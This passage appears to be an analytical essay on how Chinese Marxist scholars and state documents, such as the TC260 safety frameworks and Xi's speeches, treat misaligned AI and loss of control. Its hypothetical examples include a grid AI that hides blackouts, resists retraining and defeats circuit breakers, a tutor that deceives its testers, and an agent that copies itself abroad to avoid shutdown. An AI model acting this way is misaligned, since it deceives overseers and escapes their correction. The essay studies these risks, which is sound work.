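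The reply also accounts for time pressure, which purely technical explanations can miss. Engineers may use a score they know is a poor substitute for what they want because they have only three weeks to finish. If this is a common cause of misalignment, developers under heavy competitive pressure should produce more misaligned systems than equally skilled developers with more time. Researchers could look for that difference, though companies would have to disclose their failures.

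However, knowing why an aim arose doesn't reveal what it is or remove it. Reducing the pressure on the company behind the mathematics tutor would help more with the company's next tutor than with the one that already hides hints.

The reply also weakens the claim that AI has had no social formation. Marx wrote that the human essence is the ensemble of social relations, so people's aims are social products, and for Marxists this is part of what makes people subjects. If an AI's aims also come from society, their social origin can't show that they aren't its own. Yuan could still answer that AI has no needs. But a system that can reach its target only while running will do better if it stays on. Its behavior may then look much like that of an animal protecting its food, even though it feels nothing like hunger.

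Wang Yaqi comes closer to the objection than Yuan or Wang Shuixing. She writes that the worry about AI's evolution is less about lost jobs than about AI escaping human control and turning on people, and that it arises because what AI learns for itself is opaque. She considers turning value alignment from an ethical principle into verifiable engineering standards one of the most urgent tasks. She doesn't derive this demand from Marx, though, and elsewhere in the article she blames the logic of capital for the harm that machines do to people. She also dismisses talk of "silicon-based life" replacing "carbon-based life" as exaggerated.

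Wang Xingfu, another scholar of Marxism, measures how far the AI age has advanced by AI's autonomy and by how deeply people and machines cooperate. Marxists can evidently discuss autonomous AI without leaving their tradition, and they give up only the certainty that an AI's purposes are always people's purposes.

### Yang Qingfeng on the break between tool and agent

Some Chinese philosophers reject the tool view more directly, usually without arguing from Marx. Wang Yaqi quotes Yin Jie, who defines subjecthood less strictly, as a potential capacity for action that includes goal-directedness and autonomy. The power-grid system that hid blackouts might already qualify under that definition. Wei Yidong (2025) proposes a state between a mindless tool and a machine with a mind. Such proposals can cover systems that don't fit Marx's contrast between architect and bee, but they don't identify which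 systems are dangerous.

Yang Qingfeng, of Fudan University, compares AI's development to a rock that has cracks but hasn't yet split. Others see that development as the steady improvement of one tool, but Yang identifies three breaks in it. In the technical break, a tool becomes an agent. In the philosophical break, an advanced agent becomes a subject that has knowledge. In the ontological break, AI changes the way people exist or puts their existence at risk.

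Yang cites RT-2, a robot-control model from Google DeepMind, as evidence of the technical break. Engineers trained it on records of robot movements and on images and text from the internet, and it could work out which object to pick up as an improvised hammer. Yang sees a degree of subjecthood in this. The example does show that RT-2 could choose how to carry out a task, an ability that would help any system pursue an unintended aim. But the person giving the command still chose the task, so the example doesn't show that the robot had an aim of its own.

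Yang's thought experiment about switching off an AI is more useful. People can throw away an ordinary tool without owing it an explanation. A superintelligence that faced shutdown might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or try to talk people out of shutting it down. But an AI could copy itself or try to persuade people without feeling fear. The grid system would have resisted shutdown for the same reason it resisted retraining.

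Yang would like a superintelligence to switch itself off when people ask, and compares this to human self-sacrifice. He thinks it could do so if it took humanity as its highest end. That would solve the problem of control, but developers would have to be able to give a system this end and check that they had succeeded. Yang doesn't explain how they could do either.

He later compares people's relation to superintelligence with Abraham's faith in God, and suggests that they may have no choice but to trust it unconditionally. Such trust would be disastrous if the system were misaligned, because a system that behaves well only when it expects an inspection would benefit most if people stopped inspecting it. Yang describes the article as philosophical speculation about a possible future, so he may intend the comparison more as a warning about human weakness than as a recommendation. A follow-up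 article, *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (Yang, 2026), argues that dwelling on superintelligence as a new sales pitch or as entertainment misdirects the discussion.

Yang and Yuan both connect the greatest danger from AI to whether it becomes a subject. Yuan thinks people are safe from AI itself because it never will, and Yang worries that it might. Neither examines at length a system that falls well short of superintelligence but still works against its makers. The agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 were closer to that case. Yang does mention the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that several AI agents might conspire to avoid human supervision, which wouldn't require any of them to be conscious.

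### Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue on value deception

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue come closer to describing a misaligned agent. They argue that training an AI to adopt human values may bring out a capacity to imitate human deceit and give testers the reactions they want, so that the alignment only appears to have succeeded. The mathematics tutor that left hints out of the quizzes a teacher would read is a simple example.

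Sun and Wang argue that people miss the problem because they hold two incompatible beliefs, that they can't see how an AI reaches its decisions and that they have it fully under control. Sun and Wang trace this to the assumption that humans are the only subjects, the view of technology as a neutral tool, and a faith in technical control. Many Marxist accounts of AI also assume that technology is a neutral tool.

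Sun and Wang call the flow of values from AI to people "reverse value alignment." It also works through everyday habits. Users learn to phrase questions the way a chatbot handles best. They come to rely on its judgment, and eventually society favors ways of thinking that resemble the machine's. Sun and Wang compare this to Hegel's account of a master who becomes dependent on his servant. They add that people may start the process themselves, since their eagerness to use AI is enough.

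That admission separates most of reverse alignment from misalignment, because a perfectly obedient chatbot could make its users just as dependent. Even the discussion of deception includes deception by people, such as companies that advertise untested products as ethical. Sun and Wang therefore use "reverse alignment" for three different problems: software that deceives its testers, companies that deceive their customers, and users who hand over their judgment. Better tests would address the first, consumer law the second, and education the third.

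Sun and Wang concede that present AI is at most a "quasi-subject". They still propose a balance between two subjects, in which testers would place people and AI in situations of both cooperation and conflict to see whether their intentions stay consistent. They would also make AI a party that society can supervise and even punish. Punishing AI is a doubtful idea because it is unclear what would count as a penalty for software, and a company could try to shift its own liability onto its product.

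Sun and Wang's more practical proposals don't depend on AI being a subject. They would limit how long a system works, what it can do, how much computing power and data it uses, and how far its influence spreads. A "decay function" could gradually reduce the system's performance until it stopped working. This would reduce the damage from an undiscovered aim. But a capable agent might try to get around its expiry date, so engineers would have to put the limit where the agent couldn't change it.

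Sun and Wang rely mainly on Hegel, the sociologist Bruno Latour and Martin Heidegger. They use some Marxist vocabulary, as when they describe "AI fetishism" as a form of alienation, but they don't trace the problem to capitalist ownership. They reject the view that AI is only a tool, even though one of their grants concerns Xi Jinping's thought on culture.

### Zhao Tingyang on survival

Zhao Tingyang is a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, best known for his theory of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an ancient Chinese idea of world order. Both his critics and his admirers cite his warnings about AI. Yuan opens with Zhao's 2018 statement that AI could bring an irreparable end to humanity, or at least to human history, and argues against such fears. Yang borrows Zhao's term "upgrade of existence" for a technology or institution that opens up a new possible world and so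 changes how people exist. Yang thinks the term suits present AI but is too mild for superintelligence, and prefers "leap of existence".

Zhao doesn't argue as a Marxist in these passages, but Marxists use his work. According to Yang, the idea of an upgrade of existence was adopted by Wang Tian'en, who has written about AI and human emancipation in the journal *Marxism and Reality*. Wang Shuixing's article, which calls the end of humanity counterfactual, quotes Zhao on how technology could improve democracy but leaves out his warnings about AI.

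Zhao also describes a danger that doesn't require AI to be hostile. Wang Yaqi quotes his "pessimistic premonition", from a 2022 book, that people may die of all the good things AI creates before AI can become their ruler. A society might hand over its work and decisions to systems that serve it perfectly, until its people have no reason left to do anything. Yuan's argument doesn't rule out this danger, because such systems could remain tools throughout. Engineers who checked them for unintended aims would find nothing wrong.

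Yang also reports Zhao's view that any plan to limit AI ultimately needs global political cooperation. This casts doubt on the last step of the Marxist argument, that people who can invent a technology can also devise institutions to govern it. Rival states may all have to agree on how to control a technology that a single laboratory invented. Wang Shuixing's optimism has some basis, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But by then chemists had known how to make these chemicals as refrigerants for almost sixty years. The ozone layer could recover slowly once production fell, whereas an AI agent that copied itself to other computers would keep acting while governments negotiated.

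## "Secure and controllable": risk and loss of control in state documents

Chinese officials have written about machines that might act against people, although philosophers have not agreed on whether a machine can be a subject. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2024, lists 26 risks. The last is that AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt to "seize control from humans". This could happen without anyone misusing a system, so the committee does recognize something like a misaligned agent. The framework also lists foreign export restrictions as a risk to AI safety. Both risks fall under the official demand that AI be "secure and controllable", because officials use "controllable" for more than one kind of control.

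### Three meanings of "controllable"

In Chinese policy, *kekong* ("controllable") can refer to:

- independence, when China can go on using and improving a technology even if foreign suppliers withdraw;
- regulation, when the state can inspect or ban a technology and hold someone responsible for it;
- human control, when the people in charge of a system can direct, correct and stop it.

A system can be controllable in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose a city is choosing among three AI systems for its power grid. The first is an American system that obeys its operators and stops when told to, but the American government could ban further updates. The second is a Chinese system that runs on Chinese chips, and its maker has registered it, but it hides blackouts and interferes when engineers try to retrain it. The third is an open-source Chinese model that an engineer has altered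 at home. It does whatever he tells it to, but no regulator knows it exists.

| System | Independence | Regulation | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| American system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Registered Chinese system | Yes | Yes, once officials notice the fault | No |
| Engineer's altered model | Yes | No | Yes |

The official wording makes these meanings easy to confuse. Officials usually write *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", when they mean independence. But *anquan kekong*, the term for "secure and controllable" in AI policy, has also been used to mean independence. In 2014, China's banking regulator told banks to make at least 75 percent of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019. Foreign companies understood this as pressure on banks to buy Chinese products, and the regulator suspended the policy in 2015 after they protested.

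### The wording from 2017 to 2025

In the State Council's 2017 development plan, the call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI was mostly about regulation. The plan set a 2025 target for China to be able to assess AI's safety and manage its risks. Its main concern was employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It also described China as behind in high-end chips and core algorithms, which is a concern about independence.

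In June 2019, an expert committee set up under the science ministry made "secure and controllable" one of eight principles for governing AI. Under that heading, it asked for systems that are transparent, explainable, reliable and hard to disrupt. These are properties of the software, and engineers need most of them to direct it. The committee also repeated the State Council's aim of building official capacity to assess and manage risks. Under a separate principle, it called for research into the risks of more advanced AI in the future, but did not describe those risks.

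The same committee issued ethical norms in September 2021 that describe human control as people's right to decline an AI service, stop interacting with an AI system at any time, and suspend its operation at any time. A passenger in a driverless taxi should be able to stop it, but if every household could suspend the system that runs a city's power grid, one customer could black out a hospital. The right to suspend a system must therefore belong to different people in different cases, and the committee did not specify who holds it in each. Having the right to stop a system also doesn't guarantee the ability to do so.

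The 2021 norms state that AI must always remain under human control, and the *Global AI Governance Initiative* repeated this phrase two years later. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that "R&D entities" should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. Unlike the norms, which gave rights to AI users, the Initiative gives this responsibility to developers. It also addresses independence in its clause on supply chains, which opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

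According to the official summary of a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, Xi used "controllable" in discussing both industrial policy and safety. He wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software and build an "independent and controllable" foundation for AI. He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

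China issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. "Secure and controllable" is one of its guiding principles, alongside respect for sovereignty and a focus on development. Its safety proposals are mostly tools for regulators, such as risk assessments, graded management, testing, and shared threat information. Like the content tests for chatbots, these tools could miss a misaligned agent.

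### One risk out of 26

TC260 drew up its 2024 framework to carry out the Initiative. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it.

| Class | Group | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | Reasoning that nobody can trace |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Leaks of personal information |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Disrupted supplies of chips and software |
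| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | Automated cyberattacks |
| Application | Real world | 3 | Help with making weapons |
| Application | Cognition | 2 | Fake news spread by social media bots |
| Application | Ethics | 3 | AI becoming uncontrollable |

The passage on uncontrollable AI is one 32-word sentence in the official English version, less than 1 percent of the 27-page document. The 51-word entry on supply chains blames "certain countries" for using export restrictions to hold back others.

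The classification is odd. It treats export restrictions as an inherent risk of AI, although governments impose them. It treats AI that seizes control as a risk of applying AI, alongside social discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. TC260 may have reasoned that a system can gather resources only after someone puts it to use. But a model can learn an unintended goal during training, so developers who expect the problem to start with deployment might begin testing too late.

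"Loss of control" also appears in the entry on the economy and public safety, where the cause is "improper use or external attacks". The phrase here refers to accidents and misuse, not misaligned agents.

At the end of the framework, TC260 matches each risk with technical measures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency management and control measures. The key sectors are government departments, critical infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health. If a game company's AI agent copied itself to rented servers abroad, the measure wouldn't apply, because a game company isn't in a key sector. TC260 also suggests registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold and protecting them throughout their life cycle. That might cover the company's agent, depending on the threshold,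 which the framework does not set.

Other parts of the framework are more useful against a misaligned agent. TC260 calls for research on explaining AI's decisions and correcting its errors, partly to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems". It asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" and says commercial products should be able to revert to an earlier version. It also says users in key sectors should keep AI under human control, monitor cases where people reject its decisions, and be able to switch back quickly to human or traditional methods. But it presents the research on explanation as a response to flaws in models and algorithms, rather than to the risk of AI seizing control.

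### What changed in version 2.0

TC260 released a second version on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this version adds a third class, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of using AI on a large scale. These include lost jobs, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation.

The new version devotes more space to loss of control. China Daily (2025) reports its warning that AI might become self-aware and seek to break free of human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), identifies nearly thirty risks in the document and describes a new appendix on trustworthy AI whose first principle is human control. The appendix calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making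 authority". TC260 now suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations".

A household circuit breaker cuts the current when it passes a safe limit. An AI equivalent would presumably cut off a system's computing power, network access or tools when some measurement crossed a threshold, and one-click control would let a person do the same by hand. If the breaker on the city's power grid counts recorded outages, it will never trip, because the AI system hides them. The operators won't use the one-click control either, because their screens show no problem. The breaker would work better if it used meters in people's homes that reported to a separate computer, and if the AI system couldn't change the meters or the switch.

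Once the AI system is shut off, someone has to run the grid without it. If the company dismissed its human dispatchers five years ago, the off button may work but nobody will dare to press it. People can also have the final decision in name only. A dispatcher who has to approve 400 of the system's orders in an eight-hour shift has little more than a minute for each, which is seldom long enough to check it.

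Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the framework's most important updates. Hong says it brings existential risks into policy, and mentions weapons of mass destruction made with AI and AI that evolves uncontrollable behavior. Only the second involves a misaligned agent. The framework also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in case terrorists obtain it through AI. In that case people lose control of dangerous information rather than of the AI system, which might obediently answer the terrorists' questions. TC260 proposes keeping sensitive material out of the training data, which would do little about a system that hid blackouts.

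Marxist vocabulary appears in the discussion of jobs. The English version that China Daily quotes refers to "major adjustments in the forces and relations of production" and to a decline in the value of labor as capital, technology and data become more important. On loss of control, TC260 relies instead on engineering and management. This is sensible because a theory of wages can help explain why a company dismisses its dispatchers but can't help engineers shut down a system.

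The second version also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the level depends on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. Counting intelligence separately is an improvement, since a highly capable system may be dangerous even in a harmless job. But these factors don't include how well anyone understands the system's goals. Two equally capable AI mathematics tutors with the same number of pupils could receive the same risk level, even if engineers had studied one closely and knew almost nothing about the other.

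### Whether the framework will become binding

Neither version of the framework binds companies, but TC260 has begun to turn parts of it into technical standards. Four months after publishing the first version, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of these standards, which cover the labeling of AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer therefore expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

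Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the framework is written mainly for Chinese officials and developers, rather than as diplomacy. The second version came out during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and experts from regulators' technical bodies, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei worked on it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Both versions did come with official English translations, though, TC260 connects them to the Initiative, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the week after the second version came out. Because its main audience is domestic, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials and developers worry about than a speech to foreign guests would be.

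Official language about loss of control is limited evidence of what regulators will enforce. The labeling rules help people recognize AI-generated content but not stop an AI agent. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. In their view, the party also fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". That gives officials a self-interested reason to take misaligned agents seriously, since a system that its engineers can't control would also be beyond the censors' control.

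A government can regulate AI companies effectively even when people can't control the AI systems those companies build. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the aim of version 2.0 of the framework as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". An ecosystem consists of companies, laboratories and their products, and a government can control it by licensing and inspecting them. But even if every company in it is registered and cooperative, one of them could still have trained a system that it can't stop.

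### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, opens with four questions that he says humanity must answer. The official English of the first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese is closer to "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" Global Times' August 2026 article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, uses a similar version with "coexist". The official English sounds as though thinking machines already exist, while the Chinese leaves open whether machines have begun to think. People commonly use the Chinese verb, *xiangchu*, about colleagues and relatives.

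Later in the speech, Xi describes AI as a tool. The official English is "AI should be a trusted tool for humanity", but the Chinese is closer to "AI should *become* a *trustworthy* tool". "Become" suggests that AI isn't there yet. The difference between "trusted" and "trustworthy" matters more, because people can trust a tool that doesn't deserve it, as parents did when the mathematics tutor hid hints in its quizzes. The company could make the tutor "trusted" through advertising, but would have to make it reliable for it to be "trustworthy".

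Xi doesn't explain how a machine that thinks can remain a tool. He may not have seen a conflict, since one phrase is part of a rhetorical question and the other expresses what AI ought to be. The two phrases aren't enough to conclude that he regards AI as a subject, or that he has ruled this out.

Xi also asks countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. The Chinese words, *neisheng* and *yansheng*, are also TC260's terms for inherent and derivative risks, but the connection is hard to see in the official translation of the speech, where *yansheng* becomes "secondary". If Xi's speechwriters took the terms from the framework, the inherent risks would be mainly technical flaws, and the secondary ones would include lost jobs and pressure on resources. He mentions abuse and malicious use separately.

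An "inherent" risk therefore doesn't have to involve an AI system with aims of its own. Zeng, Wang and colleagues use the word in a similar way in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a study for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Their examples of inherent technological risks are systems that people can't interpret, that perform unreliably, or that attackers can easily fool. A system with no unintended aims could have any of these faults, though they could also make a misaligned agent harder to detect.

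The clearest reference to loss of control is near the end of the speech. In the official English, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances at a staggering speed. In the Chinese version, the faster AI develops, the more accurately people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The Chinese thus makes safety work depend on the pace of development, which the English treats as background. By the Chinese wording, if laboratories began to produce new models twice as fast, a six-month test would no longer be good enough.

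The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the "trusted tool" and the sentence on forestalling loss of control. It keeps the question about thinking machines and the demand that AI always be under human control. The omissions probably mean little, since the ministry was shortening the speech and also cut Xi's remarks about steam engines, electricity and the internet. But a foreign official who read only the summary would miss Xi's most direct words on loss of control.

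The passage on security and control covers all three meanings of "controllable". Xi wants laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which help the state regulate AI, and he wants AI to always remain under human control. He also opposes "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use against American limits on technology exports, which threaten China's independence. Most of the list of safety systems comes from the April 2025 Politburo session, but its official summary didn't mention loss of control.

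Xi also compares AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. The horse is a traditional Chinese image for speed and talent, so Xi probably wasn't making a point about AI's aims. Still, the image fits a system with aims of its own better than "tool" does, because a rider depends on training and can still fall off.

### When control fails

Most of these demands for control use the word "ensure" (*quebao*). It can express a goal, a legal duty, or an assumption that control is possible, and these meanings are easiest to tell apart after something has gone wrong.

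Suppose a company in Hangzhou publishes an open-source model. A logistics company in Chengdu uses it to build an agent that books trucks, and gives the agent access to the internet and a bank account. The agent learns that it books more trucks when nobody interrupts it. Before a planned shutdown, it rents a server in Malaysia and copies itself there.

If human control is a goal, the escape is a setback. Officials would investigate and improve the safeguards, as they do after a train crash. To track progress, they would need a metric, such as how quickly operators can stop an agent in a surprise drill. TC260's 2024 framework calls for emergency drills but sets no time limit. This reading fits Xi's instruction to keep improving the measures, since a guarantee would not need improvement. But it allows some failures, and even one could be too many if the agent were capable enough.

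If human control is a legal duty, a court has to decide who broke it. The Initiative gives the task to developers, which suggests that the company in Hangzhou is responsible. TC260's guidelines on human control apply to users in key sectors, and the company in Chengdu might argue that booking trucks isn't one. Xi's "we" includes every government at the conference. None of these texts gives a court grounds to punish either company, although a regulator could write a rule that did.

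Such a rule could require either reasonable care or a result. The company in Chengdu would not be liable under a duty of care if it had installed a circuit breaker and tested the agent properly, but under a duty to produce a result it would be liable for the escape whatever precautions it had taken. Neither rule would bring back the copy in Malaysia, so the duty would have to work beforehand, by making companies careful. If no engineer can yet guarantee that a certain kind of agent will stay under control, a strict duty to guarantee it amounts to a ban on that kind of agent. The word "always" supports such a ban, but the government probably did not intend one, because TC260 also lists "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" among its principles and the State Council wants AI throughout the economy.

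The last reading presupposes that AI is already under human control, since only then can developers ensure that it "always remains" so. Someone who assumes this will plan how to keep control but not how to regain it. The emergency measures count against this reading to some extent, since officials don't prepare for emergencies they consider impossible. But officials who plan to use a circuit breaker still assume that it will work. To stop the copy in Malaysia, the Chinese authorities would need to find the server, persuade another country to shut it down quickly, and check for further copies. TC260's 2024 proposals for emergency plans and sharing threat information would be a start, though they don't mention an agent that has left the country.

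The official texts fit the first reading best, because they describe control as something to keep working toward. But a government can announce control as a goal before anyone knows how to achieve it, and can keep promoting more capable systems in the meantime.

Some researchers close to the party want more attention to the worst case. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, argues in *From Second-Order Prevention and Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (2025) that existing studies treat AI safety as an ordinary social risk and focus on its process and outcome, with too little attention to its source and aftermath. He asks readers to imagine a "Chernobyl accident" in AI. His proposals include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy, meaning backups that still work when the main safeguard fails. For the agent in Chengdu, redundancy might mean that the bank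 could freeze its account and the network provider could cut its connection if the company's own switch failed.

Human control is easier to guarantee when people can keep AI out of a decision. In November 2024, Xi and the American president Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments can honor this by never connecting an AI system to the launch procedure, without having to understand any system's goals. It would be much harder to keep AI out of power grids, hospitals and truck bookings, where the "AI Plus" program is meant to introduce it.

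## How far the doctrine explains the scarcity of misalignment scenarios

Chinese writing on AI contains few scenarios like that of the truck-booking agent that copied itself abroad before a shutdown. One possible explanation is that official Marxism treats the dangers of AI as social and controllable, so Chinese institutions say little about systems that pursue aims of their own. This explanation combines three claims:

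1. Content: the doctrine has no category for misaligned agents.
2. Frequency: Chinese institutions seldom discuss them.
3. Cause: the institutions seldom discuss them because the doctrine lacks the category.

The third claim, that the doctrine explains the scarcity of misalignment scenarios, can be false even if the other two are true. China's tax law also has no category for misaligned agents, but that doesn't explain why the scenarios are scarce.

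### Whether the doctrine has a category for misaligned agents

Ideological commentary mostly lacks a concept of misalignment. A Global Times (2026) commentary on Xi's Shanghai speech repeats that AI must be "secure and controllable" but leaves out his remark about preventing loss of control. Its examples of dangerous technology are the steam engine, textile machinery and railways, which it connects to inequality, colonial conquest and world wars. The writer judges a technological revolution by who benefits and who makes the rules. That standard suits a dispute over chip exports, but it doesn't help with an AI system that would break the rules regardless of who made them.

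*How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (Bell, 2026), an essay by a sympathetic outsider, also lacks a misalignment scenario. Bell considers what China's two official traditions would want from self-driving cars, robot caregivers and AI teachers. He suggests making caregiver robots ugly so that patients don't grow attached to them. He doesn't consider a robot that hides a patient's falls because its training rewarded a clean record. The essay is short, so the omission is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern in the Chinese articles on labor and alienation.

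State technical bodies do recognize misalignment as a risk. TC260's 2024 framework includes AI that seizes control. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report with two kinds of "frontier risk", AI that develops self-awareness and "alignment resistance", according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety. The term "alignment resistance" would fit the power-grid system that interfered with its own retraining.

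The content claim is therefore true of most Marxist commentary but not of official policy as a whole. The commentators could also have drawn on Marx's writings to discuss misalignment, since he compared bourgeois society to a sorcerer who had lost control of his powers.

### How often Chinese researchers study the problem

The best available count of research papers is more than two years old. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers on the safety of advanced models to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It counts nearly 15 a month over the last six months it covers, up from 6 a month over the previous seven, or roughly 130 in all. Alignment was the most common subject. The report identifies 11 main research groups, most of them at universities.

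These numbers contradict any claim that Chinese scientists ignore AI safety, but they don't measure how many study misaligned agents. Concordia AI's "alignment" category includes both research on whether a model's values carry over between languages and early work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The count also leaves out safety research on smaller models. Without the total number of Chinese AI papers, nobody can calculate what share concerns safety, and a fair comparison with the United States would need the same count for that country.

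Some Chinese research does concern misaligned agents. A group at Tianjin University built a set of tests that includes "power-seeking" and "reward myopia". In 2025, the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models, covering strategic deception and self-replication as well as help with cyberattacks and weapons. Import AI, an American newsletter, said the findings "rhyme with" those of Western laboratories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Chinese researchers have also tried to measure how readily AI agents copy themselves.

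Misalignment scenarios are rarer in official testing. CAICT observes that foreign safety tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values. The Concordia AI newsletter issue that covers self-replication also describes official guidelines for AI emergencies, which mention frontier risks only briefly. The claim that misalignment scenarios are scarce is therefore much stronger for regulators than for university laboratories.

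### What surveys show

In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities in April 2024 through online forums open only to current students. The table compares the students' answers with those from American polls from 2022 and 2023 that Corvino and Li cite.

| Answer | Students in Beijing | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
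| Oppose a pause | 43% | 19–25% |
| Expect more good than harm from AI | 80% | 35% |
| Think AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |
| Expect AI to become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| Rank of misaligned AI among possible causes of extinction | Last | Last |

The students were less worried than the Americans on most of these questions. The comparison is rough because it is between students at two elite universities and the general public, and because the polls used different wording and scales. When another American pollster asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years, fewer people thought it likely.

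The last row shows that Americans also ranked misaligned AI last, behind dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, even though they never took the compulsory political courses at Chinese universities. This weakens the claim that those courses made misaligned AI seem remote.

Marxism isn't needed to explain the students' optimism either. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 percent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, the highest share in any country polled. Corvino and Li point out that people in many other developing countries are also more optimistic than people in the West. Few of those countries teach Marxism, but many have recently seen incomes rise as new technology arrived.

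Chinese respondents may have given answers they thought were safe, especially since the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. But when asked which AI risk concerned them most, 27 percent chose surveillance or loss of privacy, a politically sensitive answer in Beijing. Existential risk was the second most common choice. Many students apparently thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction but still considered extinction one of its most serious risks.

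### Whether anyone blames the doctrine

The most direct evidence that the doctrine causes the scarcity would be researchers saying that they had dropped a project, or been told to by a reviewer, because it conflicted with Marxism. The closest substitute is *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection by four specialists, three of whom attended the Shanghai conference. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control is "largely absent" from their priorities. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information.

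None of the reasons in Graylin's account involves labor, the human essence or the difference between a tool and a subject. This is weak evidence against the causal claim, because he doesn't say he asked about ideology, and engineers might not raise it with a visitor from an American think tank.

The doctrine could also affect engineers who never think about it. If party leaders believed that AI's dangers came only from people, they would write rules about people and content, and laboratories would follow them. This is the most plausible form of the causal claim, but the party would write similar rules to control information even if it had no theory of machines, just as governments that reject Marxism censor political speech.

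Several prominent Chinese scientists have discussed misaligned agents openly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. Both men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Their reputations may give them protection that a young lecturer would lack, but their statements show that the subject isn't forbidden.

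### The same formulas with different warnings

Chinese officials began to say more about loss of control while the doctrine stayed fairly constant, which suggests that the doctrine did not determine how much they said. The main formulas were all in use by October 2023 and were still in use in July 2026, when Xi called for better measures against loss of control. By then, TC260 had added circuit breakers to its framework and created a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

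The warnings continued that autumn. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* includes a September issue on the AI regulator's concern about loss of control and another on version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

Something other than the formulas must explain the increase. An obvious candidate is the progress of AI systems, which became able to carry out long tasks on their own during these years. Sheehan and Singer describe the second version of the framework as a response to recent advances, including models that reason step by step and the spread of open-source models.

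A doctrine that stayed the same can't explain why officials began to discuss misaligned agents, but it might have delayed that discussion by teaching their advisers to look for a human culprit. To find out, researchers would need to compare China with a country that has similar technology and politics but a different official philosophy, and there is no close match.

### The same subject in different journals

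Writers in Marxist journals discuss AI mainly in terms of labor, value and alienation, while philosophers of science have discussed deceptive systems. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue published their article on AI that fakes good values in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, a philosophy-of-science journal that shares its name with an unfinished book by Friedrich Engels. Sun works in the student affairs department of Southeast University's party committee and studies the moral education of young people. That someone in this position wrote about deceptive AI is some evidence that official ideology does not keep scholars away from the subject.

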